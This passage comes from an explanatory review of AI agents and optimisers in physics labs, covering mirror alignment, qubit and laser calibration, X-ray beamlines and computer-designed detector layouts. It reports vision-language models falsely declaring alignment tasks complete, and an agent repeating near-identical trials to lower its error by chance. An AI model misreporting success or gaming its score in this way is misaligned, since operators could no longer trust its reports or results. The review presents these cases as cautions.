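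Nobody told the agent which method to use, and it used different ones in different runs. In the best run, it found that changing the digit moved the bright spots on the camera more than it changed their brightness. It divided one mask into 49 blocks, measured the spot each block produced, and calculated where to send each spot so that the correct region would receive the most light. It then tuned this design on the device. Another run split the other mask into four sections, each with its own lens and prism, and some runs kept the original masks and corrected them with small shifts and lenses.

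The best run classified 96.8 percent of the test digits correctly. Two conventional methods, which randomly vary the mask pixels and favour the changes that score well, reached about 52 percent with the same budget. The team also trained masks on a digital twin, a simulation fitted to this device, and these reached 96.3 percent. Fitting the twin alone took about 67,000 images.

The headline result slightly overstates the agent's performance, because the best run began with notes and code from an earlier session whose measurements did not count towards its budget. Three runs with some form of earlier notes scored 89.2, 91.3 and 96.8 percent, so the agent came close to the digital twin but did not reliably beat it. The run that started from the task description alone reached 91.1 percent, still far ahead of the conventional methods.

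The two conventional methods also did not use Bayesian optimisation, which could not have handled several hundred thousand separate pixels. The agent's main advantage was that it tuned a few lenses, prisms and shifts instead of individual pixels. At Sandia, an autoencoder did the equivalent job with 50,000 example patterns. Images helped the agent find its designs, but in tests on the digital twin it outperformed the better conventional method even when it received only a single score for each attempt.

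*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with Bayesian optimisation. A robot mixed three dyes and water to match how a target mixture absorbed light at three wavelengths. Bayesian optimisation matched the first two targets after 21 and 34 mixtures and failed to match the third within 48. The agent, Claude Opus 5, matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The prompt labelled the quantities only x and y, so the agent could not use any knowledge of colour.

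The agent started with equal parts of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone, and then fitted curves that level off at high concentrations. It never used the Bayesian optimisation software available to it. The agent's choice of first mixtures probably explains much of its lead, because the Bayesian program began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent needed fewer than 12 in total on two of the three targets. Each method was run only once per target, and the Bayesian program used mostly standard settings, so the comparison shows that an agent can compete on a small problem but not that it generally wins. The agent took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and the Bayesian program took 16, a trivial difference given that the robot needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure each one.

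### Settings that are not on the list

In *Inspiration from machine learning on example of optimization of the Bose-Einstein condensate*, Kumpilov, Pershin and colleagues (2023) in Moscow used a Gaussian process to adjust the power of two laser beams during the last stage of cooling thulium, a magnetic metal, into a condensate. They first fixed the stage at 11.8 seconds, and the best settings were close to the edges of their allowed ranges. The researchers took this as a sign that the gas needed longer to cool, and extended the stage to 14 seconds and later to 16.8.

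The researchers also had to change the score to a weighted sum of cooling efficiency and the number of condensed atoms, with weights they chose themselves. Cooling efficiency, their original score, stops being useful once a condensate forms. The number of condensed atoms would not have worked alone because every run without a condensate would score zero, however close it came to forming one.

The condensate then stopped growing at about 20,000 atoms, even though the program was bringing more and more atoms to the brink of condensation. The researchers guessed that atoms were colliding in threes in the dense gas, with two binding together and the released energy throwing atoms out of the trap. The magnetic field affects how often this happens, but the program could not change it. The researchers moved the field from 3.91 gauss to 4.80, tried two other values, and ran the optimiser again. The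 condensate grew to as many as 40,000 atoms. Kumpilov and colleagues describe the idea as a pure guess inspired by the optimiser's behaviour, and only later found a theoretical paper that had predicted the effect for rubidium.

An optimiser can show that a setting on its list does nothing, as the Australian one did with the disconnected control, but it has no way to represent a setting that is missing from the list. The thulium program might well have found a better value for the magnetic field if the field had been on its list from the start, but somebody would first have had to think that it mattered. People also have to specify the dangers. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes how extra safeguards at SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan, keep stray radiation below a threshold, because badly chosen settings can trigger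 an emergency shutdown of the beam.

The experimenters also set the score. By changing one exponent in theirs, Vendeiro and colleagues could make the same apparatus produce either more atoms at a higher temperature or a smaller but purer condensate. Each result was good by the score used to obtain it, and the program had no basis for preferring one score to the other. A score can also reward something other than what the experimenters want.

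Agents remove part of this limitation. Oguz's agent came up with its own settings, although people still chose the device, the digits and the measure of success. Qin's agent correctly worked out that its remaining error was mostly noise, then used many of the mixtures it had left on near-identical repeats to try to get a lower error by chance. A person would probably have ended the experiment, but the harness called for 48 mixtures and a lower error.

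Some groups now combine the two approaches. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system in which a user states the goal in ordinary language, and an agent sets up the numerical optimiser, watches the run and repairs problems. The optimiser keeps its own record of the measurements. Such an agent could notice that the score had stopped improving and propose adding a magnetic field to the list, as the thulium researchers did themselves.

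## Aligning, calibrating and repairing the apparatus

The programs that tuned cold gases and optical masks all started with an apparatus that worked. Getting an apparatus to that point can take longer than the measurements. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the calibration of quantum processors as slow, repetitive work that often yields no physics directly. Experimenters have to redo it when the settings drift.

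Optical alignment is slow because a small error can remove the signal needed to correct it. When a mirror tilts, the beam it reflects turns by up to twice the angle of the tilt, and the error in the beam's position grows with distance. On one optical bench at MIT, a full turn of an adjustment knob tilts a mirror by 0.027 radians, or about 1.5 degrees. This can move the beam 15 millimetres at the next mirror, 28 centimetres away, which is enough to miss a mirror 25 millimetres across. No light then reaches the detector, and a reading of zero doesn't indicate which mirror is wrong or which way to turn it.

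The parts also depend on one another. Turning one mirror changes where the beam hits the next, so an experimenter may have to adjust the same knobs several times. Choi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* that moving a part by tens to hundreds of micrometres can make an optical system unusable, and that vibration or a temperature change can undo a finished alignment.

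Lost hours matter most at large shared facilities, many of which have more applicants than they can serve. At a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off X-rays, visiting teams get limited time at an experimental station called a beamline. Arun Bansil, a physicist quoted in Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment*, said that a good part of that time goes on aligning the sample. *EAA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate beamlines, describes tuning the optics and searching for features of interest as repetitive jobs.

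### Aligning mirrors from camera images

In September 2026, Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues at MIT tested whether vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, could align optics from camera pictures. *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* describes three tasks, each with ten starting misalignments hidden from the models. At every turn the model received one camera image and returned one command, which a robot arm or motors on the mirror mounts carried out. The model could see all its earlier commands and images, but it never received a score.

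The easiest task was a Michelson interferometer, which splits a laser beam in two, sends each half to its own mirror and recombines them. The model could control four motors, two on each mirror, and had up to 60 turns to bring both beams to the centre of the camera. At the start, one or both beams could be out of view. In a typical run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moved one mirror along one axis and noted which spot moved, in which direction and how far. After a few moves, it could work out how to set the mirror to centre the spot. Once the beams overlapped, they formed an interference pattern that hid their separate centres. The model therefore moved each beam away until it was visible on its own, then moved it back and checked that the overlap returned.

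In the two-mirror cavity, the camera shows a bright beam and a much fainter one that has made an extra round trip between the mirrors. The model had two motors and 50 turns to put the faint beam on top of the bright one. The faint beam vanishes both when it is aligned, because the bright one drowns it out, and when it leaves the picture. To tell these cases apart, the model has to tilt the mirror slightly each way and see whether the faint beam reappears on opposite sides of the bright one.

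The relay uses four mirrors, with eight motors in total, to send a beam around a rectangle. At the start, no light reached the end of the path. Each model had 100 turns and could use any of them to move the camera to one of eight places with a robot arm. The models generally moved the camera back to the first mirror, where there was light, then worked along the path one mirror at a time. If the beam disappeared, they sometimes returned the camera to an earlier place.

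Lopez and colleagues counted these successes:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferometer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| Two-mirror cavity | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | not tested | 0 of 10 |
| Four-mirror relay | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not tested | not tested |

The interferometer results differed more than they appear to in the table. The team measured error as the sum of the two beams' distances from the centre of an image 1,920 pixels wide. GPT-5.6 Sol's final error averaged 75 pixels, compared with 161 for Google's Gemini and 182 for Anthropic's Claude, whose beams often overlapped imperfectly. In the cavity experiment, the difference between nine successes and six could still be due to chance with so few runs, but Alibaba's smaller Qwen model clearly failed.

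All three models tested on the cavity declared the task complete in every run, but half of those 30 declarations were false. GPT-5.6 Sol also declared success in its one failed relay run. It had mistaken a diffuse red glow for the beam at the first camera position, and it ended with a similar glow on the final camera. A laboratory therefore needs to check separately that the task is complete before it starts measuring.

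The prompts also gave the models a lot of help. For the interferometer and the cavity, the prompt explained how to identify each beam, how to find settings on either side of the target and how to verify the result. These two tasks therefore test a model's ability to follow a procedure using images more than its ability to devise one. The relay prompt described the layout and the camera positions but let the model decide the order of the steps.

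Real motors add errors. Backlash is slack in a screw or gear, so a motor that reverses turns a little before the mirror follows. Drift is slow movement without any command. The models had to cope with both, and the relay prompt warned them that a motor might not have moved as commanded. Lopez and colleagues did not measure how much time or accuracy the models lost to these errors, and the failures they explain came from misread images. GPT-5.6 Sol made progress at about the same rate in simplified simulations, whose description mentions neither backlash nor drift, which suggests, though only indirectly, that the errors had little effect. The scores for the interferometer and the cavity also relied on the commanded motor positions, so a motor that did not move as commanded could have made those scores wrong.

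In the same simulations, the team gave Bayesian optimisation the exact alignment error as its score. It did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the interferometer and was more precise on the cavity. On the relay it failed every time, because every setting that left the final camera dark had the same score. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the optimiser could not move the camera, and a person could have moved it and let the program align one mirror at a time. But deciding where to look was the model's main contribution here. Lopez and colleagues suggest using a model to find a signal and then a conventional optimiser to refine it.

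### Placing the parts with a robot arm

Some of the same researchers built the robot-arm platform that IAIFI describes. *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics* (Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A user requests an optical set-up in ordinary language. A language model with extra training on four standard layouts proposes a position for each part, and a second model writes the robot's commands. The arm places parts to within about half a millimetre and 0.2 degrees. A mirror that is 0.2 degrees off shifts the beam by 7 millimetres over a metre, so a motorised alignment tool then turns the mount's knobs, guided by a camera or light detector. The platform built and aligned a working Michelson interferometer this way.

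Choi and colleagues went on to build a laser from ten parts scattered on a table. People supplied the layout and had already mounted each part in a housing with a marker that the cameras could recognise. To centre a part, the arm makes a small trial move and a camera measures the effect. If the beam starts a distance y from its target, and moving the part by Δx shifts the beam by Δy, the next move is

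−Δx(y + Δy) / Δy

If the beam is 2 millimetres off and a trial move of 0.5 millimetres reduces this to 1.6, the formula gives a further move of 2 millimetres. The formula assumes that the beam shifts in proportion to the part, which is only roughly true, so the system repeats the step until the beam is close enough. Bayesian optimisation then set the angles of the cavity mirrors. In a test from ten starting positions, it brought the beams together every time, usually in five or six steps.

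The team then deliberately disturbed the finished laser. In ten trials they moved a lens by roughly a centimetre. Using a camera on the arm, the system compared the parts' positions with stored ones and put the lens back. The laser worked again every time, after just under three minutes on average. In ten more trials they turned all four mirror knobs by random amounts between 30 and 60 degrees. The optimiser restored the laser in nine, taking about three minutes on average. Neither repair used a language model. Both relied on a record of the working laser, so the system only had to restore a known state. A burnt-out component or a dirty lens would need a different kind of repair.

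### Recovering a laser's frequency

QuEra's quantum computers need lasers that stay at exact frequencies. A feedback circuit locks each laser by continuously comparing it with a reference and correcting it. The laser can run steadily at several separate frequencies, called modes, and a disturbance can push it from one to another. The feedback may then hold the wrong frequency so steadily that the laser appears to be locked correctly. To recover, an operator has to sweep a coarse control far enough to leave the wrong mode, ease it back until the laser enters the right one, and check the wavelength against an absolute reference.

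QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude used the Model Hardware Standard to develop its recovery program on a test laser. Claude could read the same instruments as the engineers, try a recovery on the equipment and revise its code based on the result. More than once, the supervising laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, stopped Claude from pursuing an approach that looked right but was wrong.

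The finished controller reads the instruments, classifies the disturbance and runs the matching recovery. It reports success only if the signal from the reference cavity shows a lock and the measured wavelength matches the target. QuEra tested it 100 times on each of seven types of fault, and it recovered the correct frequency in 695 of the 700 trials. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the wavelength had stayed the same, and roughly 10 to 14 seconds when the laser had jumped to a distant wavelength. QuEra says a human expert needs 5 to 10 minutes, plus travel time to the laboratory if the lock breaks at night.

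The five failures had the same cause, which QuEra describes only as a condition of the test equipment, not a fault in the controller's logic. Each time, the controller correctly reported that it had failed, and the lock was back before the next trial.

The finished controller runs without Claude, so it never has to wait for a model's reply, which can take longer than the quickest recoveries did. Engineers can also inspect the whole program before they rely on it. But the controller follows only its written code, so it can't handle faults that the code doesn't cover. QuEra's engineers had the same problem with an earlier recovery script, which took a team with four kinds of expertise two to three weeks to write.

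All these figures come from QuEra, which makes the machines the controller is meant for. The company does not describe a timed trial behind the human figure, and it gives no success rate for the older script, which would be the more useful comparison. The laser also changed modes on its own 43 times during the project, and the controller recovered it every time. These natural faults are a better test than staged ones, although 43 straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 percent.

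The agent also tuned the lock by adjusting twelve feedback settings that affect one another. After each change, it measured the noise across the whole frequency range, and the system reversed any change that broke the lock. None of the roughly 12,500 trials made the laser change modes. Before tuning, the lock broke 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards, it held throughout an unattended test of about 19 hours. At the old rate, it would have broken about 30 times in that period.

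QuEra checked the tuning with an instrument whose readings the agent had not been optimising. The agent's settings matched a specialist's manual tuning across most of the range and also suppressed a resonance near 220 kilohertz, which the specialist had missed because the usual instruments did not show it. This check is stronger evidence than the noise reduction alone, because an agent can improve the reading it optimises without improving the laser. The tuning process still uses the model while it runs, unlike the recovery controller.

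### Starting up a quantum processor

A superconducting qubit is an electrical circuit, cooled almost to absolute zero, whose two lowest energy levels stand for 0 and 1. Microwave pulses move the circuit between these levels. Every qubit needs its own pulse frequency and strength, and these drift, so a processor with a hundred qubits needs hundreds of measurements before it can calculate anything.

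The Oxford system k-agents divides this work among several agents. Cao and colleagues gave it a calibration procedure written in ordinary language, and the central agent divided the procedure into stages. The agents that evaluate the data examine plots, often with the help of example plots of success and failure. Each stage needs only a small part of the history, so the text the model has to process stays short.

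In one test, the researchers deliberately set a qubit's frequency and pulse settings wrong. The agents' first frequency measurement showed too few oscillations for a reliable estimate, so they repeated it over a longer time and then completed the calibration. The researchers also asked the agents to find settings for a gate, an operation that links two qubits. The agents could vary the frequency and strength of the microwave drive. As a rule of thumb, the researchers told them to strengthen the drive after a success, and to weaken it or move its frequency away from the qubit's after a failure. The search took three hours, cost less than five dollars in model output and found working settings at 4,726 megahertz. The agents then used the calibrated gates to put three qubits into an entangled state, in which they have to be described together.

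Cao and colleagues report that this matched the performance of human experts. However, they used only three of the processor's 16 qubits, and they describe single demonstrations of each calibration, not a success rate over many attempts. The only large test was of translating instructions into code, where the best model was right 97 percent of the time on a set of 80.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, took on a whole processor with 112 qubits at a laboratory in Beijing. Their agent ran in Claude Code on a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that they had trained on records of earlier calibrations. It followed a library of "skills", which are written procedures with tests for accepting each result and instructions for what to do after a failure. For each qubit, the agent worked through roughly this sequence:

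| Step | What the agent measures | When it accepts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout frequency | The dip in a microwave signal that marks the circuit used to read the qubit | The dip exceeds three times the noise |
| Qubit frequency | The peak in the qubit's response as the drive frequency changes | The peak exceeds three times the noise |
| Pulse length | How the chance of excitation rises and falls as the pulse gets longer | The curve fits well and belongs to the right energy levels |
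| Pulse strength | The strength at which a pulse excites the qubit fully | The curve fits well and the strength is within a set range |
| Readout | How well the signals for 0 and 1 can be told apart | The measured error rates are acceptable |
| Relaxation time | How quickly an excited qubit loses its energy | The decay fits a clean curve |
| Fine frequency | The oscillation that appears when two pulses are separated by a growing pause | The curve fits well and the frequency error is close to zero |

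The pulse-strength step finds the pulse with an area of π. The last step, a Ramsey measurement, is more sensitive and reveals even a small error in the drive frequency. If the drive is off the qubit's frequency by 100 kilohertz, the result goes through one full oscillation for every 10 microseconds of pause. The oscillation also fades, which shows the dephasing time, or how long the qubit keeps the timing that a calculation depends on.

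For most steps, a good fit means that the curve accounts for at least 90 percent of the variation in the data. If a result fails its test, the agent can return to an earlier step. For example, an oscillation with the wrong pattern suggests that the agent has found the wrong pair of energy levels, so it searches for the qubit's frequency again.

The agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in 4.7 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the full chip. They timed both on 16 randomly chosen qubits, and the agent took 0.6 hours while the expert took 3.8. The results agreed within measurement uncertainty on 14 of these qubits and differed only in the strength of the readout signal on the other two. When the team repeated the calibration three times on eight qubits, switching the system off in between, the frequencies varied by about 120 kilohertz, or roughly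 0.003 percent.

The agent did worse than the expert on dephasing time, with a median across the chip of 7.9 microseconds against the expert's 14.4. The frequency of these qubits depends on a magnetic field, and at one field strength small fluctuations in the field hardly change it. The expert tuned every qubit to that point, while the agent only came near it. Xu and colleagues correctly attribute the difference to the operating point and not to a defect in the chip, but choosing a good operating point is part of calibration.

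The 4.7 hours include time for reconnecting cables by hand, so the description of the run as free of human intervention needs qualifying. The researchers planned to refine the skills on a 16-qubit chip, try them on the large one and return to the smaller chip if problems appeared, until a run passed without help. The result therefore shows what a mature set of procedures can do, and a first attempt on an unfamiliar type of chip might go less well. A working quantum computer would also need calibration for two-qubit gates and for interference between neighbouring qubits, which this run left out.

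In a separate test, the agent had to follow a new procedure for a different 16-qubit chip. The version used on the large processor did so in all six sessions. Two smaller models with similar training failed, and one of them repeated the procedure it had learned instead. Training on past calibrations can therefore make a model worse at detecting that the task has changed.

### Aligning samples in an X-ray beam

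A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives the condition as nλ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers of atoms, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. If the crystal's orientation is slightly wrong, the detector shows almost nothing. Finding the first reflections is therefore slow, but if the crystal's structure is known, two suitable reflections are enough to calculate its orientation and the positions of all the others.

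In July 2026, Zhantao Chen and colleagues described an "AI X-ray scientist" for this task in Nature Machine Intelligence. The agent uses an existing language model without special training. It reads the detector and sends commands to the diffractometer, which turns the crystal and the detector. According to a summary by Lopez and colleagues, the agent searched for reflections and aligned them on both a virtual beamline and a real one at SLAC, a national laboratory in California. At SLAC, it determined the crystal's orientation.

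During the test, a motor that positions the sample did not behave as expected. Northeastern University reports that the agent detected the problem, changed its approach and accounted for the fault in later steps. A fixed script would probably have stopped or continued with the crystal in the wrong place. Bansil, who took part in the research, presents the agent's recovery as the mark of a real scientific collaborator. The university's account doesn't give the number of trials, so it doesn't show how often the agent would recover from such a fault. UT Austin notes that the study dealt specifically with sample alignment. People still chose the crystal and decided what to learn from it.

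A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York has published much more about how people and agents divide the work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) used a group of Claude agents in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours of active work. The samples were films of tiny particles packed in regular patterns. One agent operated the beamline, another analysed the scattered X-rays, and a third set up a Gaussian process to choose where on the film to measure next. A lead agent passed on requests from a single scientist, who could change the goal during the run.

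Setting up a basic experiment of this kind used to take about six hours at this beamline, and usually needed experts in measurement, analysis and optimisation. With the agents, it took one scientist around two hours, and Luthra and colleagues estimate that a basic set-up would now take about one hour. When the scientist asked for a change to the search, such as a new goal or a different region, the median time to the first measurement under the new rules was 22 minutes. These times exclude the one-time work of connecting the agents to the beamline.

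Success is harder to define here than for a mirror, because the goal kept changing. The team therefore saved every message between the scientist and the agents, and used another model to trace who introduced, caught and fixed each error. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61 percent of the errors, depending on the session, and caught many of its own. More than one participant was involved in 59 to 68 percent of corrections. The scientist also made mistakes. The lead agent spotted a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and the analysis agent used a calibration sample to show that the stated distance to the detector was inaccurate.

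The agents tended to find faults in code and records, while the scientist noticed results that looked physically wrong. In one case, the search was supposed to move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres. The lead agent had confirmed this setting, but the scientist saw on a map that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 millimetre grid. The setting had no effect, and an agent then corrected the code. The scientist also noticed that the program had fitted directions to data that contained no real signal. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that one scientist at one beamline is a narrow basis for general conclusions, but these examples show why the instrument's behaviour needs to be checked as well as its settings.

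### Clear signs of success and reversible actions

Agents have done well at these jobs partly because the right outcome is known beforehand. Two beams should overlap, a laser should have a certain wavelength, and a qubit's response should follow a familiar curve. The right outcome was also known when Reed and colleagues used an agent to calibrate a magnetic-resonance spectrometer. An experiment that looks for something new has no known outcome to compare its results with.

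A clear sign of success is useful only if the system checks it. QuEra's controller had to pass two separate tests before it could report a recovery, and it correctly reported its five failures. The models that aligned the cavity relied on their own assessments of success, which were wrong half the time. A laboratory could reduce such errors by having an ordinary program make the final check wherever a simple measurement can confirm success.

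Most of the actions were also easy to undo. A motor can turn a mirror back, and a program can restore a laser's old settings. Cao and colleagues say that their agents were very unlikely to damage the quantum processor and could try again after a failure. Actions in X-ray experiments are harder to undo because, as Luthra and colleagues point out, measuring can permanently alter the sample. If an agent spends an hour searching for the right angle, the beam may have changed the crystal by the time the agent finds it.

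## Designing new experimental layouts by computer search

The systems described so far tuned, aligned or repaired an apparatus whose parts people had already chosen and connected. A layout search also selects the parts and the paths that light or particles take between them. In a laser experiment, it may add a mirror, send a beam around a ring or leave out a detector.

Mario Krenn, now a professor at the University of Tübingen, began searching for experimental layouts by computer as a student in Vienna, after a whole research group had failed to find a set-up that would show a certain quantum effect. According to stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor*, he described the available components mathematically, spent a few hours programming and left the computer running overnight. By morning it had produced a layout that met the requirements. Krenn told stol.it that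 the method is a huge optimisation problem and has little to do with chatbots. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, by Jonathan Klimesch and colleagues, reviews the field that has since developed and was published in Nature in September 2026. It covers several areas of physics in which computer-designed experiments promise more precise results than human designs, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*.

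### How a layout search works

The program needs a way to describe every possible layout in the same terms. For experiments with single photons, Krenn's group uses a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. In Krenn's scheme, each point is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a pair of photons, one in each of the two paths it joins. A number on the line, called its weight, gives the pair's quantum amplitude. Take four paths, a, b, c and d, with a detector at the end of each. All four detectors fire together only if the photon pairs cover every path once, which can happen in three ways. The amplitude for this is

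w(ab)w(cd) + w(ac)w(bd) + w(ad)w(bc)

The three terms can reinforce or cancel one another. Setting a weight to zero removes that source of photon pairs from the experiment.

For larger optical instruments, the program can use a template with far more parts than any sensible design needs. Many of the parts are beam splitters, which reflect a share R of the light and let the rest through. When R is 0, the part has no effect on the light, and when R is 1, it is an ordinary mirror. As Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* explains, a program can therefore add or remove a part by gradually changing R, so it can search layouts with the same methods that people use to tune settings.

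A simulation then predicts how each layout would perform, and a formula turns the prediction into a score. If **x** is the list of all the numbers that describe the layout, the program looks for the **x** that minimises

L(**x**) = D(**x**) + α₁P₁(**x**) + α₂P₂(**x**) + …

D measures how far the layout is from the goal. Each P is a penalty for breaking a limit, such as the power a mirror can withstand, and people choose the weights α.

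Suppose the goal is to detect a small change in the phase φ of the light in one arm of an interferometer. One beam splitter, with reflectivity R₁, divides a laser beam between two arms, and another, with reflectivity R₂, recombines them. A sensitive layout is one in which the share of light reaching the detector changes steeply with φ. That slope is

2√(R₁(1 − R₁)R₂(1 − R₂)) sin φ

With R₁ = 0.1, R₂ = 0.5 and φ = 90°, the slope is 0.3. The program calculates the gradient, which is how much the slope changes with a small change in each number, and uses it to raise R₁ to 0.5, where the slope peaks at 0.5. If the template also includes a third beam splitter that diverts a share R₃ of one arm's light to an unused exit, the slope is multiplied by √(1 − R₃). The program therefore lowers R₃ to zero, and a clean-up step deletes that beam splitter. This leaves a Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which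 physicists have used since the 1890s.

A gradient search can also get stuck. If R₁ and R₂ both start at zero, the slope is zero, and changing either one alone does not improve the layout. In practice, searches therefore start from many random layouts. Other searches avoid gradients and try adding, removing or exchanging whole parts. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) describes a program, Klaus, that combines a search based on logical rules with continuous numerical optimisation to find the smallest layout that works.

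### A photon experiment that somebody built

Krenn's first program, MELVIN, assembled standard optical parts into layouts and applied what it had learned from simple problems to harder ones. It found new ways to entangle several photons that each have more than two possible states. Its simplest layouts seemed counterintuitive because they could be asymmetric, according to the University of Vienna's *Quantum experiments designed by machines*. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* recounts that in 2016, when one result made no sense, Krenn first suspected a bug. The later graph method was orders of magnitude faster.

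The clearest success of the graph method is in entanglement swapping. Photons A and B start out entangled, as do C and D. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a scheme in 1993 in which a joint measurement on B and C leaves A and D entangled, although A and D have never interacted. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a program called PyTheus to look for the best way to do this, and the result looked nothing like Zeilinger's design. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn was convinced it must be wrong. The layout was simpler than the original and used ideas from multiphoton interference, a separate field. A mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and showed that it works.

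Other designs in the review were also built in the laboratory, according to Techno-Science, but many exist only in simulation, including all the gravitational-wave detectors below.

### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave stretches space slightly in one direction while squeezing it in another. LIGO, which has two detectors in the United States, made the first direct detection in 2015. Each detector splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms that form an L. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the returning beams interfere.

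In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better detector layouts. They estimate that one laser, two detectors and three mirrors or beam splitters allow 3,420 arrangements. With five mirrors or beam splitters there are about 2.6 million, and with eight there are more than a billion, even without counting layouts where light travels in a ring. Each arrangement also has reflectivities, distances and mirror masses to set.

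Their template is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. Light enters from three sides and a detector reads the fourth. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and one of five by five has 463. The score for a frequency range from f₀ to f₁ is

L = ∫ log S(f) df + αP(damage) + βP(bleaching)

where S(f) is the noise at frequency f divided by the detector's response to a wave, so smaller is better. (The paper prints a minus sign before the integral, which would suit the inverse ratio.) The penalties apply when too much light passes through a part or reaches the light detector. The program evaluated S at 100 frequencies. With fewer, it found useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies it checked and poor in between.

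The search program, Urania, kept a pool of thousands of layouts. It repeatedly picked one, favouring those with good scores, changed it slightly at random and improved it using gradients. Another part of the program deleted components that made no difference. Scores improved in jumps separated by long periods of little progress. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor, mostly because the simulation was slow. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) replaces that simulation with a faster neural network.

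The comparison was with LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to the present detectors. Krenn and colleagues first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. They found 59 better designs:

| Target | Frequencies | Designs | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
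| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Neutron stars after a merger | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are the largest gains in each range, and the averages are lower. For supernovae, the best design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager. For merged neutron stars, the average is 4.1 times, which would let the detector survey nearly 69 times the volume of space, because volume grows as the cube of distance. But the layout that achieves this is too complicated to build. The version that the team simplified by hand is half as sensitive, so it would survey about an eighth of that volume.

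LIGO uses a beam splitter to divide the light from one laser between its arms. In most of the designs the team examined, a separate laser feeds each arm through the more reflective of its two mirrors, and the beam splitter at the corner combines the light that comes out. The general-use design needs two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager needs one 152-watt laser.

The general-use design also sends the outgoing light through an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the detector. Quantum fluctuations in the laser's brightness move the mirrors, which disturbs the phase of the light. The brightness and phase disturbances are therefore related, and the loop shifts the light so that they partly cancel at the detector. A little of the light also returns to the arms, which improves the sensitivity at 30 hertz by a further factor of 1.4.

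Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, told Quanta that he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team took months to understand it, and eventually connected it to principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari said that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 percent more sensitive from the start with these ideas. His estimate is for the existing detectors and does not appear in the paper. The gain is smaller than those in the table, but a detector that can pick up sources 10 to 15 percent further away surveys a third to a half more space.

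Caltech Experimental Gravity says the designs contain entirely new physics ideas, which is a slight overstatement. The paper notes that Ronald Drever had proposed a similar way of feeding the arms, and that the loop resembles a known method of reading out the light. The search combined these ideas in a way that specialists had not in four decades of work on LIGO.

### What it would take to build one

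Krenn and colleagues expect that most of the designs would fit on LIGO's existing sites without new kilometre-scale vacuum tubes. The lasers would be a harder problem, because two separate lasers would have to stay synchronised more precisely than current technology may allow. Engineers could instead split the beam of one laser and send half into each arm.

Heat is another problem. It keeps the molecules in a mirror's coating jiggling, which looks like a change in the arm's length. The search left this noise out, and the first simplified designs had far too much of it. The team then required every light path to be at least five metres long, so that the beam would spread over more of each mirror and average out the jiggling. Even so, the general-use design would need better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. The supernova design depends on 10-gram mirrors, which are hard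 to keep cool under intense light.

The team also tested the effect of small errors in the parts. Retuning the lasers and phases corrected for most errors in a single part, but Caltech Experimental Gravity notes that manufacturers would have to make some reflectivities accurate to about 0.1 percent. Engineers would still need to show that they can hold all the mirrors in position at once, which the simulation did not cover.

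### Agents that propose designs

Particle detectors are well suited to design by computer because physicists already have reliable simulations of them, as *Designing particle physics experiments with artificial intelligence* points out. A detector's shape also has to match the software that reconstructs particles from its signals. *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Differentiable Full Simulations* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts both together for a calorimeter, a device that measures a particle's energy by absorbing it. People still had to make sure the tasks the agent proposed were relevant to the experiment.

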